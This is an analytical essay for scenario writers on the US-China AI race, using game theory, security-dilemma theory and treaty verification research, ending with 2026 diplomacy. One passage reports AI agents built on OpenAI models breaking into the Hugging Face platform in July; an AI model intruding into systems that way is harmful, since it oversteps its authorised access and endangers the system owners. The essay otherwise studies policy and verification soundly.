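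Europe before the First World War could be placed in two of these cells. Its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, so they behaved as if they were in the doubly dangerous world. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, and Jervis thinks the period would have been doubly stable if the leaders had understood their own technology. A scenario author therefore has to say what governments believe about AI as well as what AI can do.

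Nobody can defend a city against nuclear weapons, but Jervis treats mutual deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for defence, because an attacker would be destroyed in turn. This holds as long as each side's weapons would survive a first strike.

### What the variables look like for AI

Whether AI favours attack depends on the target. The most serious case is a nuclear arsenal, since a state that could destroy its rival's weapons in one strike would no longer need to fear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon considers this case in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks AGI would not make a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence possible. Nobody could test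 such an operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off any network. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that rival governments share.

If Fearon is right, defence keeps its advantage where it matters most. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. Even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, a government might attack because it feared that its rival would soon be able to carry one out. Fearon's argument can therefore be correct without making anyone safer. The same problem arose in 1914, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives a similar warning.

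The target could also be an AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They compare it to mutual assured destruction, which is reassuring only if the threat of sabotage stops states from making the bid. In nuclear deterrence, the weapons needed to retaliate survive a first strike, so states have little reason to hurry. An AI project that a rival can easily wreck is more like an unprotected missile, which Jervis thought dangerous because its owner has to use it before losing it. An author who uses this idea should explain what the victim of sabotage could still do afterwards.

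Whether states can tell offensive AI from defensive AI is easier to judge, because several of the contributors think that at present they mostly cannot. Sarah Kreps notes that AI has no equivalent of missile counts, since progress is contained in data, private code and computing clusters. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This is an attempt to change Jervis's second variable. If it worked, the dilemma would weaken even without more trust between governments.

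Fearon's view and Vaynman and Volpe's together put AI in the world with the milder dilemma, where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive preparations look alike. If leaders believe that AI could disarm them, they will act as if they were in the doubly dangerous world. These are arguments rather than measurements, and a scenario set could reasonably include both worlds.

### When does restraint pay?

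Jervis also treats the dilemma as a choice between cooperating and defecting. Suppose two states can each either restrain their AI development or race. The invented numbers below show how much a state values each result, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

| Result for a state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
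| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter's first choice is to cooperate, and the only reason not to is doubt that the others will.

Let p be the probability that the other state restrains. In the Stag Hunt, restraint is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance of the other state's restraint at 80 per cent will restrain, and one that puts it at 50 per cent will race, even though both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome.

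In the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing alone is worth 5, so the expected value of racing is 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Restraint is worth 4p, which is at least 2 + 3p only if p is at least 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. A state would therefore race even if it were certain that the other would hold back, and both would end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

An author who writes "states will race" without giving a reason is in effect assuming the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the author would have to explain why each government puts the other's chance of restraint below two-thirds. Few authors say which game they have in mind. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, criticizes public discussion for mostly taking the Prisoner's Dilemma for granted.

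The choice between 3 and 5 is a claim about AI that an author can argue for. The value should be 5 if a lone leader would gain lasting dominance at little risk to itself. 3 becomes more plausible if the leader might lose control of its own system or a rival could soon copy that system, because the leader then has less to gain from racing alone.

The payoff from restraining alone also matters, and Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. If a state that restrains alone gets 1 instead of 0, restraint in the Stag Hunt is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and the required probability drops from 2/3 to 1/2. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever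 course the technology takes. These measures could raise the payoff from restraining alone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also proposes resilience, combined with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. But raising the payoff from 0 to 1 would not be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where racing would still be worth 2 + 3p against 1 + 3p for restraint.

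Making a race worse does not necessarily produce restraint either. Suppose that racing alone is still worth 5 but both racing is worth −1, the worst result for both sides. Racing is then worth 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1, and restraint is at least as good only if p is at most 1/2. So a state should hold back if it expects the other to race, and race if it expects the other to hold back. This is the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way.

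### What the formal models add

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race. It examines how the competing teams' research capability, their enmity and the uncertainty of their information affect how much care they take, and so how likely a disaster is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) say in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that this model leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest in the race. Their own model concentrates on those incentives.

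In the simplest version, two countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI and get a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for risks such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war between great powers.

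The result depends on whether

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same ranking of outcomes as the Stag Hunt.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 3, restraint becomes a stable choice, provided that each country expects it of the other. Under these payoffs, restraint is at least as good as acceleration when the other country's probability of restraint is at least the left side divided by c. That threshold is again 2/3 when c is 3, but only 1/10 when c is 20.

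Mutual acceleration also remains stable, however large c is. A country whose rival accelerates will bear the shared cost anyway, so it may as well improve its chance of being first. This assumes that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer added to the danger, a country would have some reason to hold back even when its rival did not. Abraham and colleagues list the equal-cost assumption among those that could change the game, along with the assumption that both countries see the same risks and benefits. The assumption of shared perceptions seems especially doubtful for a technology whose dangers are still in dispute.

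*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) builds a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the first, a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and proliferation. These risks play broadly the same role as c in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

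*Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes as in the Stag Hunt, with mutual restraint first and racing alone second. It reaches this ranking by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence both reduce the risks of a race. That increase makes cooperation viable in the paper's final table, so a sceptic should question the reasons for it before arguing about human nature or the character of the Chinese government.

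States can also race despite a shared risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose deploying first is worth −10 to a state and coming second is worth −30. Both states would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather be first than second. In the paper's view, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs.

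The two papers differ largely in what they compare racing with. *Against racing to AGI* compares it with joint restraint, whereas the suicide region arises because each state compares leading with following. An author who writes that catastrophic risk will bring states together needs to explain why a government that holds back could expect its rival to do the same.

### Could a faster race be safer?

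The Perry World House and RAND collection contains a sharp disagreement about how fast to develop AGI. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", the years in which everyone expects a transformative technology but nobody knows how close the others are to it. This uncertainty leads to miscalculation, as she thinks it did between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. Faster development would shorten this period if rivals could observe each other's progress. AGI might then help calm crises by simulating how other governments would react to a blockade or sanctions.

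Brundage thinks the problem is that developers under pressure to move quickly neglect safety and security, and he sees this happening already. AI companies once held back models for many months but now often give outside testers a few days or weeks, and three leading companies state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He accepts that better safety processes explain part of the faster pace, but not all of it.

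The two also expect very different timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, a faster race would remove little uncertainty, and there is very little time to make the systems safe.

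Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. She assumes a moderate level of transparency, with published evaluations and visible computing use, but concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, which a faster race could make worse. Knowing more also doesn't always reassure leaders. Jervis remarks that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. A scenario in which speed brings stability should therefore explain why governments would show each other their progress and why this would reassure them.

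### If intentions can never be known

An offensive realist such as John Mearsheimer would object that all this depends too much on p. If states can never be certain of each other's intentions, no sensible leader would rely on a two-thirds chance of restraint. Jervis accepts much of the premise, saying that leaders cannot bind their successors and that even perfect inspection cannot rule out a later change of aims.

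He does not accept that states must therefore assume the worst. How sure a government needs to be of the other side's restraint depends on what it would lose by being wrong. If restraining while the other side races is worth 1.9 in the Stag Hunt, only slightly less than the 2 from a mutual race, restraint is the better choice once the other side's probability of restraint reaches about 9 per cent. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see rather than race today, even though the future is uncertain.

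The offensive realist's best answer is that AI leaves no time to wait, because a rival with a lead of a few months could make it permanent. That may be true, but it is a claim about the technology. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, as Fearon does, can accept everything offensive realists say about intentions and still doubt that falling behind would be fatal. The offensive realist could also argue that states want dominance for its own sake or as the only real safety, so that racing alone has a payoff of 5. Better knowledge of intentions would not help in that case, but the race would also no longer be a tragedy in which both states preferred restraint.

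### Signs that an author has assumed the dilemma

The clearest sign that a security dilemma has been assumed rather than argued is that mutual restraint is missing from the options. In 1903, a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did. It recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A scenario set has the same gap if its futures include an American lead, a Chinese lead and a race between equals, but no future in which both countries hold back.

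Another sign that the dilemma is assumed is a sentence such as "neither side can afford to fall behind" with no account of what would happen to the side that did. To support the claim, the author would need to explain what the leader could do to the laggard, how soon, and why the laggard's nuclear weapons would not prevent it.

It also helps to check how governments in the story interpret each other. If every new data centre alarms the rival, the author has assumed that nobody can tell a civilian project from a military one. The Centre for Future Generations at least states a related premise openly in its Arms race scenario, so readers can disagree with it.

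A useful test is to change one fact in the scenario and see whether the governments would act differently. For example, military AI might run only on hardware that inspectors could recognise, or a country six months behind might be able to catch up by copying. If the two governments would still race in exactly the same way, the author has assumed the security dilemma.

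## Checking a branch that ends in a treaty or an international agency

In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A treaty branch, meaning a path in a scenario set that leads to a binding agreement or an international agency for AI, therefore needs something that changes this incentive. Liberal institutionalists rely on repeated dealings between states. Whether these are enough to make a government comply depends on several conditions, and a scenario that moves directly from an accident to a summit to a signed treaty may not include any of them.

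### What the branch needs

Some of the conditions come from Keohane's *After Hegemony*. Others come from "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy" (1985), which he wrote with the political scientist Robert Axelrod, and from "The Rational Design of International Institutions" (2001), by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal.

1. Repeated dealings. Axelrod and Keohane argue that states cooperate more readily when they expect to meet again, care about those later meetings, and have roughly as much at stake each time.
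2. Detection of cheating, soon enough for the others to act on it.
3. A penalty that somebody will impose. Two states can simply go back to racing. In a larger group, each may leave the trouble and expense of punishing a cheat to the others.
4. Gains that neither side fears to share. In Grieco's terms, k has to be low or the gap in gains small, unless somebody offers a side payment.
5. A body that states will fund and admit to their facilities. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to centralise information when they are unsure of each other's behaviour, and to want flexible rules when they are unsure how the world will turn out. Both kinds of doubt apply to AI.

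Keohane also argued that an institution is easier to maintain than to create, which helped him explain why the post-war economic institutions outlasted American dominance. AI has no such institution yet, so a scenario author has to say who would take on the work of creating the first one, and why.

### How good detection has to be

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (4 each for restraint, 2 each for a race, 5 for racing alone) show how these conditions combine when the game is repeated. Suppose two states agree to restrain AI, and each will return permanently to racing if it catches the other cheating. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in any one round. Let w be the weight a state gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, so w = 0.9 means the later payoff counts for 90 per cent as much.

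Cheating brings in 1 extra (5 − 4). A state that gets caught then loses 2 (4 − 2) in every later round, and these losses add up to 2w + 2w² + 2w³ + …, or 2w/(1 − w). The state only gets caught with probability q, so honesty pays if

q × 2w/(1 − w) ≥ 1, which is the same as w ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

If detection is certain (q = 1), w has to be at least 0.33, so even a rather impatient government will comply. If inspectors catch only one cheat in five (q = 0.2), w has to be at least 0.71. If they catch none (q = 0), no weight below 1 is enough. The condition is the same whether a state cheats once or keeps cheating until somebody notices.

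Frequent checks help a lot. A government that values next year at 0.7 of this year would cheat under one annual check with q = 0.2. But it values next month at about 0.97 of this month, so monthly checks that are each as good as the annual one would be more than enough to keep it from cheating. The formula leaves out false alarms. If inspectors sometimes accuse an honest state, a permanent penalty will eventually destroy a treaty that both sides wanted to keep, and a milder penalty deters less.

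### When one round decides everything

All of this assumes there will be a next round. If the first state to build some AI system could dictate terms to everyone else from then on, nobody could punish it for breaking the agreement. Its weight on future rounds would be zero, and the formula always requires at least 0.33, so the agreement would fail even with perfect inspectors. This is why Axelrod and Keohane want the stakes to stay roughly regular.

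A contest that might end soon is an intermediate case. Suppose a state has a w of 0.9 but thinks there is an even chance that this round will be decisive. Its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is enough if detection is certain but too low if q is 0.2. If it puts the chance of a decisive round at 70 per cent, the weight drops to 0.27, which is too low for any inspection regime to work. A bigger prize raises the weight needed. If racing alone is worth 20 instead of 5, w must be at least 0.89 even when cheating is always detected.

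Some leaders talk as if a single round of competition decides the outcome. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". A government that believes this has little reason to sign a treaty and even less reason to comply with it.

Inspectors can still make the agreement work if they find a secret project early enough for other states to respond. Suppose the project needs a year to become decisive. If inspectors would find it within three months, other states have nine months to respond, but inspectors who need eighteen months would find it six months too late. A careful treaty branch therefore states how long a secret project would take to become decisive and how long other states would take to discover and respond to it.

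### Mearsheimer's objection

In "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994), Mearsheimer argued that institutions have little independent effect on what states do, because they merely reflect the distribution of power. He also thought institutionalists focused too much on cheating and neglected states' worries about relative gains, especially in security.

Keohane and Lisa Martin replied a year later in "The Promise of Institutionalist Theory". They agreed that states build institutions out of self-interest, but wondered why governments would spend so much on institutions that made no difference. An institution can be a product of power and still affect later events. They also argued that relative gains matter a lot in some conditions and hardly at all in others. Even where relative gains matter, they thought institutions can help by showing each side how the gains are being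 divided.

We can use Grieco's formula to estimate how much harder relative gains make a treaty to keep. A state that races alone gets 5 while its rival gets 0. With k at 0.5, the gap of 5 is worth a further 2.5, so the gain from cheating rises from 1 to 3.5. The weight that states must put on the future for the treaty to hold then rises from 0.33 to 0.64 if detection is certain, and from 0.71 to 0.90 if q, the chance of detection, is 0.2. On these numbers, relative gains make agreements harder to keep, as Mearsheimer argues, but Keohane and Martin are right that agreements remain possible.

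### What happened to real treaties

In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why two states that arm against each other seldom agree to stop, even though they often end up where they could have been without spending the money. Their explanation is that monitoring shows that a state is complying but can also show where it is weak. If monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival would also help that rival attack, there may be no level of monitoring that both sides can accept.

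They develop a formal model and compare it with three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arming between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The cases therefore cover a large share of what a theory of arms control has to explain, but three are too few to show how often the trade-off is what prevents a deal.

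If inspections reduce each state's security by s in every round that the agreement lasts, the condition becomes w ≥ 1/(1 + q(2 − s)). The numbers below are invented, and the model is far simpler than Coe and Vaynman's.

| Inspections | Chance of detection, q | Cost in security, s | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Very intrusive | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
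| Intrusive and revealing | 1 | 2 | No weight is enough |

Perfect inspections that expose many of a country's secrets are barely better than poor inspections that expose none. This problem could be acute for AI, because inspectors would have to see so much of what a country keeps secret. A scenario in which "inspectors gain full access" needs to include the host government's reason for letting them in.

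Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties of all kinds for "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects" (2022), and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their designers wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more through socialisation and norms than through slow legal processes.

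These averages can be wrong in either direction. Comparing members with non-members understates a treaty's effect if the treaty also changes how non-members behave, and overstates it if only states that would have behaved well anyway join. Still, an AI treaty between great powers would have more in common with the security treaties than with a tariff agreement. I would treat an AI treaty with no stated enforcement as likely to disappoint, and I would expect an author who disagrees to explain why.

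### What proposals for AI agencies assume

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models for an agency. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and might monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on safety. Several of the writers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and one of them, Snidal, also co-wrote "Rational Design".

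Ho and colleagues list eight functions an international AI body could serve and mark which would help with geopolitical risks, such as the pressure on governments to go easy on their own companies. They give a clear "yes" only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Developing or distributing AI jointly gets a "maybe", while safety research, building consensus and setting standards get a "no". A future with a well-run scientific panel could therefore still involve an AI race, yet scenario authors tend to treat all such bodies as interchangeable signs of cooperation.

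They acknowledge that the useful functions would be hard to carry out. They expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", although they think the great powers might share an interest in safety. They list getting states to join as one of the main challenges and suggest, more speculatively, that access to jointly developed AI could be an incentive. That incentive would address the fourth condition, but a state that fears its rival may not want the rival to have the technology.

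Detection may also get harder with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and cheaper projects are easier to hide. A branch in which a treaty lasts for a decade has to account for this falling cost.

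In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in monitored facilities. To deal with falling training costs, it would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. But research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. If it did, governments would already prefer joint restraint to racing while others held back. The game would then be a Stag Hunt, and the treaty would mainly serve to reassure each government that the others would hold back too.

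Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about detection in the RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six largely independent ways of checking large AI projects. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each of six independent methods caught only one cheat in five, the chance that at least one would catch a given cheat would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.74, and the weight needed on the future would fall from 0.71 to 0.40. But a clever cheat would look for one trick that defeats several methods at once, such as a hidden data centre full of undeclared chips. Much of the equipment also needs further development and testing, so a scenario set in the next year or two can't assume that inspectors have it.

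Existing bodies are far weaker. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that international frameworks for AI have multiplied, but only a few states take part in the most important ones. It also finds that states still make the decisions, mostly as non-binding commitments. It cites a United Nations advisory body that found no comprehensive global framework in 2024. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can carry out inspections.

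### How far the nuclear analogy carries

Many treaty branches borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. A scenario author can choose between two quite different episodes in these works.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority. It failed, and one study in Hatz's review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came more than twenty years later. They think it became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If this is right, an AI treaty that freezes an American lead has poor prospects, and one that keeps dangerous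 systems away from third parties has better ones. Readers should be suspicious of a branch that reaches a global agency soon after the first big accident, because the Baruch Plan failed on a similar timetable.

The analogy is weaker on detection. Inspectors can measure uranium, but AI is largely software that changes quickly and that anyone can copy. Several researchers therefore propose controlling chips the way governments control fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, who make the most detailed case for this, acknowledge that chips are harder to find because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a finished model has no counterpart in nuclear history. In an earlier paper, Baker argues that if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare early, they could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have coped with.

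The difficulty of keeping a project secret may help the inspectors somewhat. In his study of the Manhattan Project, also in Hatz's review, Toby Ord emphasises how much Soviet spies learned despite the strict security at Los Alamos, and warns that a leading AI project therefore could not count on keeping its lead. The spies' success also suggests that q is above zero even without a treaty, since if a project's ideas leak, its existence is likely to leak too.

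Many writers object to an "IAEA for AI", a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event has created agreement about the danger as Hiroshima did. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can supply concepts, show what failed and make bold proposals thinkable. A scenario author can benefit from the analogy in the same ways, but can't get a probability from it, because there was only one early nuclear age and it could have gone differently.

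### The diplomacy of 2026

The US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). At the next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

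In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that before the channel can work, both governments would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Such a break-in happened in July, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

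In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that, as next steps, he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

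Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. China's foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement would be enough, or how anyone would check compliance.

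The leaders could put a position in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

### What each theory makes of these steps

A realist would see little here to explain, because nobody has given up any power. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quoted the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, as wanting "strategic stability" with China while insisting on a "favorable balance of power" in the region.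 Defensive realists would also expect a narrow arrangement like a hotline, because both sides are safer if neither mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack.

An institutionalist would notice how often the two sides now meet. Colby was speaking days before a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi in a single year, and military officials had held talks on crisis communications and safety at sea in November. These contacts satisfy the first of the five conditions and perhaps part of the second. There are no inspections or penalties, but an incident channel can work without them because it mainly helps two governments that both want to avoid a misunderstanding. A ban on autonomous attacks would be harder to sustain without them, because a commander who expects to lose may be tempted to break it, and software leaves few traces that a rival could see. Progress is slow even where violations are easy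 to detect. The Korea Times reports that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, with American officials divided over it.

Constructivists would be most interested in the vague Shenzhen understanding. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later a very different American president claimed a similar understanding that covers all major military operations. A taboo could begin this way, with leaders repeating and widening a rule until breaking it becomes embarrassing. But a taboo depends on people invoking it in public, and so far only one of the two governments has publicly described this rule as a limit on its armed forces. *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that many conflicts over AI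 come from misunderstanding, and that joint work on things like safety testing would build trust one item at a time.

None of this amounts to a treaty yet. In the Straits Times explainer *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A scenario that starts from the situation in December 2026 and ends in a treaty with inspections needs a definition of cheating, a way to detect it, a penalty for it, and a reason for Washington to accept the kind of international body it now rejects.

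## Deciding whether states' aims can change

Inspectors, penalties and repeated meetings work on governments whose aims stay the same. An author can build a whole scenario set on the assumption that aims are fixed, and most published sets come close to this. The assumption is a reasonable simplification over a short period, but over a longer one it excludes some futures that a planner would want to know about.

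### What fixed aims leave out

In the earlier deal, states A and B pool the results of their safety tests. Grieco's k measures how much a state minds falling behind. If an author fixes A's k at a high value, A refuses the deal until somebody offers better terms. If A's k falls far enough during the story, A accepts the original terms. A state's k can also rise, and then an agreement that both sides were keeping could collapse without any cheating.

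Holding states' aims fixed also leaves out some effects of policy. Suppose a set of scenarios compares tighter export controls with joint safety research, and China wants the same things in both cases. The author can record what the controls do to China's supply of chips, but not whether they convince Chinese leaders that the United States will never accept them as equals. A ministry that relied on the comparison would ignore that effect when choosing between the policies.

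Whether states' aims can change also affects what happens when the inspectors leave. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint ends soon after enforcement does. But if both governments come to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, and each will hold back without any threat of punishment if it is confident enough that the other will too.

### Anarchy with more than one logic

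In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) made the best-known case for letting states' aims change. He imagines two states meeting for the first time, neither with an urge to conquer. A realist would tell each to assume the worst. Wendt answers that no society could exist if people always acted on the worst possibility, and that they instead act on probabilities, which they learn from what others do. For example, we would treat aliens as enemies if they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, but if they came in one ship and seemed to say that they came in peace, we would probably try to reassure them in return.

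Each exchange adds to what the two sides expect of each other, and after enough exchanges these expectations settle into roles. On this account, a security dilemma results from many rounds in which each side frightened the other.

Wendt considers the objection that a single aggressive state could force all the others to arm. He accepts that with only two states, the victim must defend itself or suffer the consequences. With many states, he thinks the outcome depends on when the aggressor appears. States that already treat an attack on one as an attack on all can defend the victim together, but states that already distrust each other cannot. The cause of the aggression also matters, since a state that became aggressive because it was mistreated might respond to reassurance.

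Fiammenghi calls Wendt's slogan that anarchy is what states make of it "true in a trivial sense", because power politics would end if every state refused to take part. That is little help to a government whose rival has not refused, so a scenario author still needs to explain how two armed and suspicious states move from one role to another.

Wendt's 1999 book describes three cultures of anarchy, which roughly match three kinds of security system in his 1992 article. The systems differ in how a state regards another state's gains. Grieco's formula can express this difference, although Grieco assumed that k is always above zero. The values of k below are invented.

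| Culture | What states expect of each other | k | Value of the pooling deal to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity | Attempts to conquer or destroy them | 2 | −1 |
| Rivalry | Respect for their right to exist, but force in some disputes | 0 | 3 |
| Friendship | No war between them, and help against outsiders | −0.5 | 4 |

When k is −0.5, A cares about B's gain as much as its own, so it values the deal at 4, the average of 3 and 5.

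In *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt argues that the world moved from enmity to rivalry some centuries ago. States now hardly ever disappear through conquest, small ones thrive, and wars between states are rare and usually limited. In the 1992 article, he had asked why the United States does not seize the Bahamas, which it could easily do. He answered that American leaders recognise the Bahamas as a sovereign state and so have no interest in taking it. He anticipated the realist reply that the islands are not worth the trouble, and argued that the lack of interest itself comes from recognition.

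Wendt thinks change is usually hard, though people often take him to mean that it is easy. States can follow the rules of a culture because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they believe the rules are right. The more deeply shared ideas have shaped what a state wants, the harder those ideas are to change. Enmity can also persist because arms races create domestic groups that profit from them and lobby for more spending. Wendt cites the suggestion that the American and Soviet militaries had a common interest in keeping the Cold War going.

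### Two routes to new aims

Wendt describes two ways states' aims can change, one slow and one deliberate. In the slow one, states cooperate for selfish reasons and gradually come to see themselves as partners, as he thinks the countries of Western Europe may have done between 1950 and 1990. He admits that this works badly where it is most needed, because states that fear each other will not accept the risks of cooperating.

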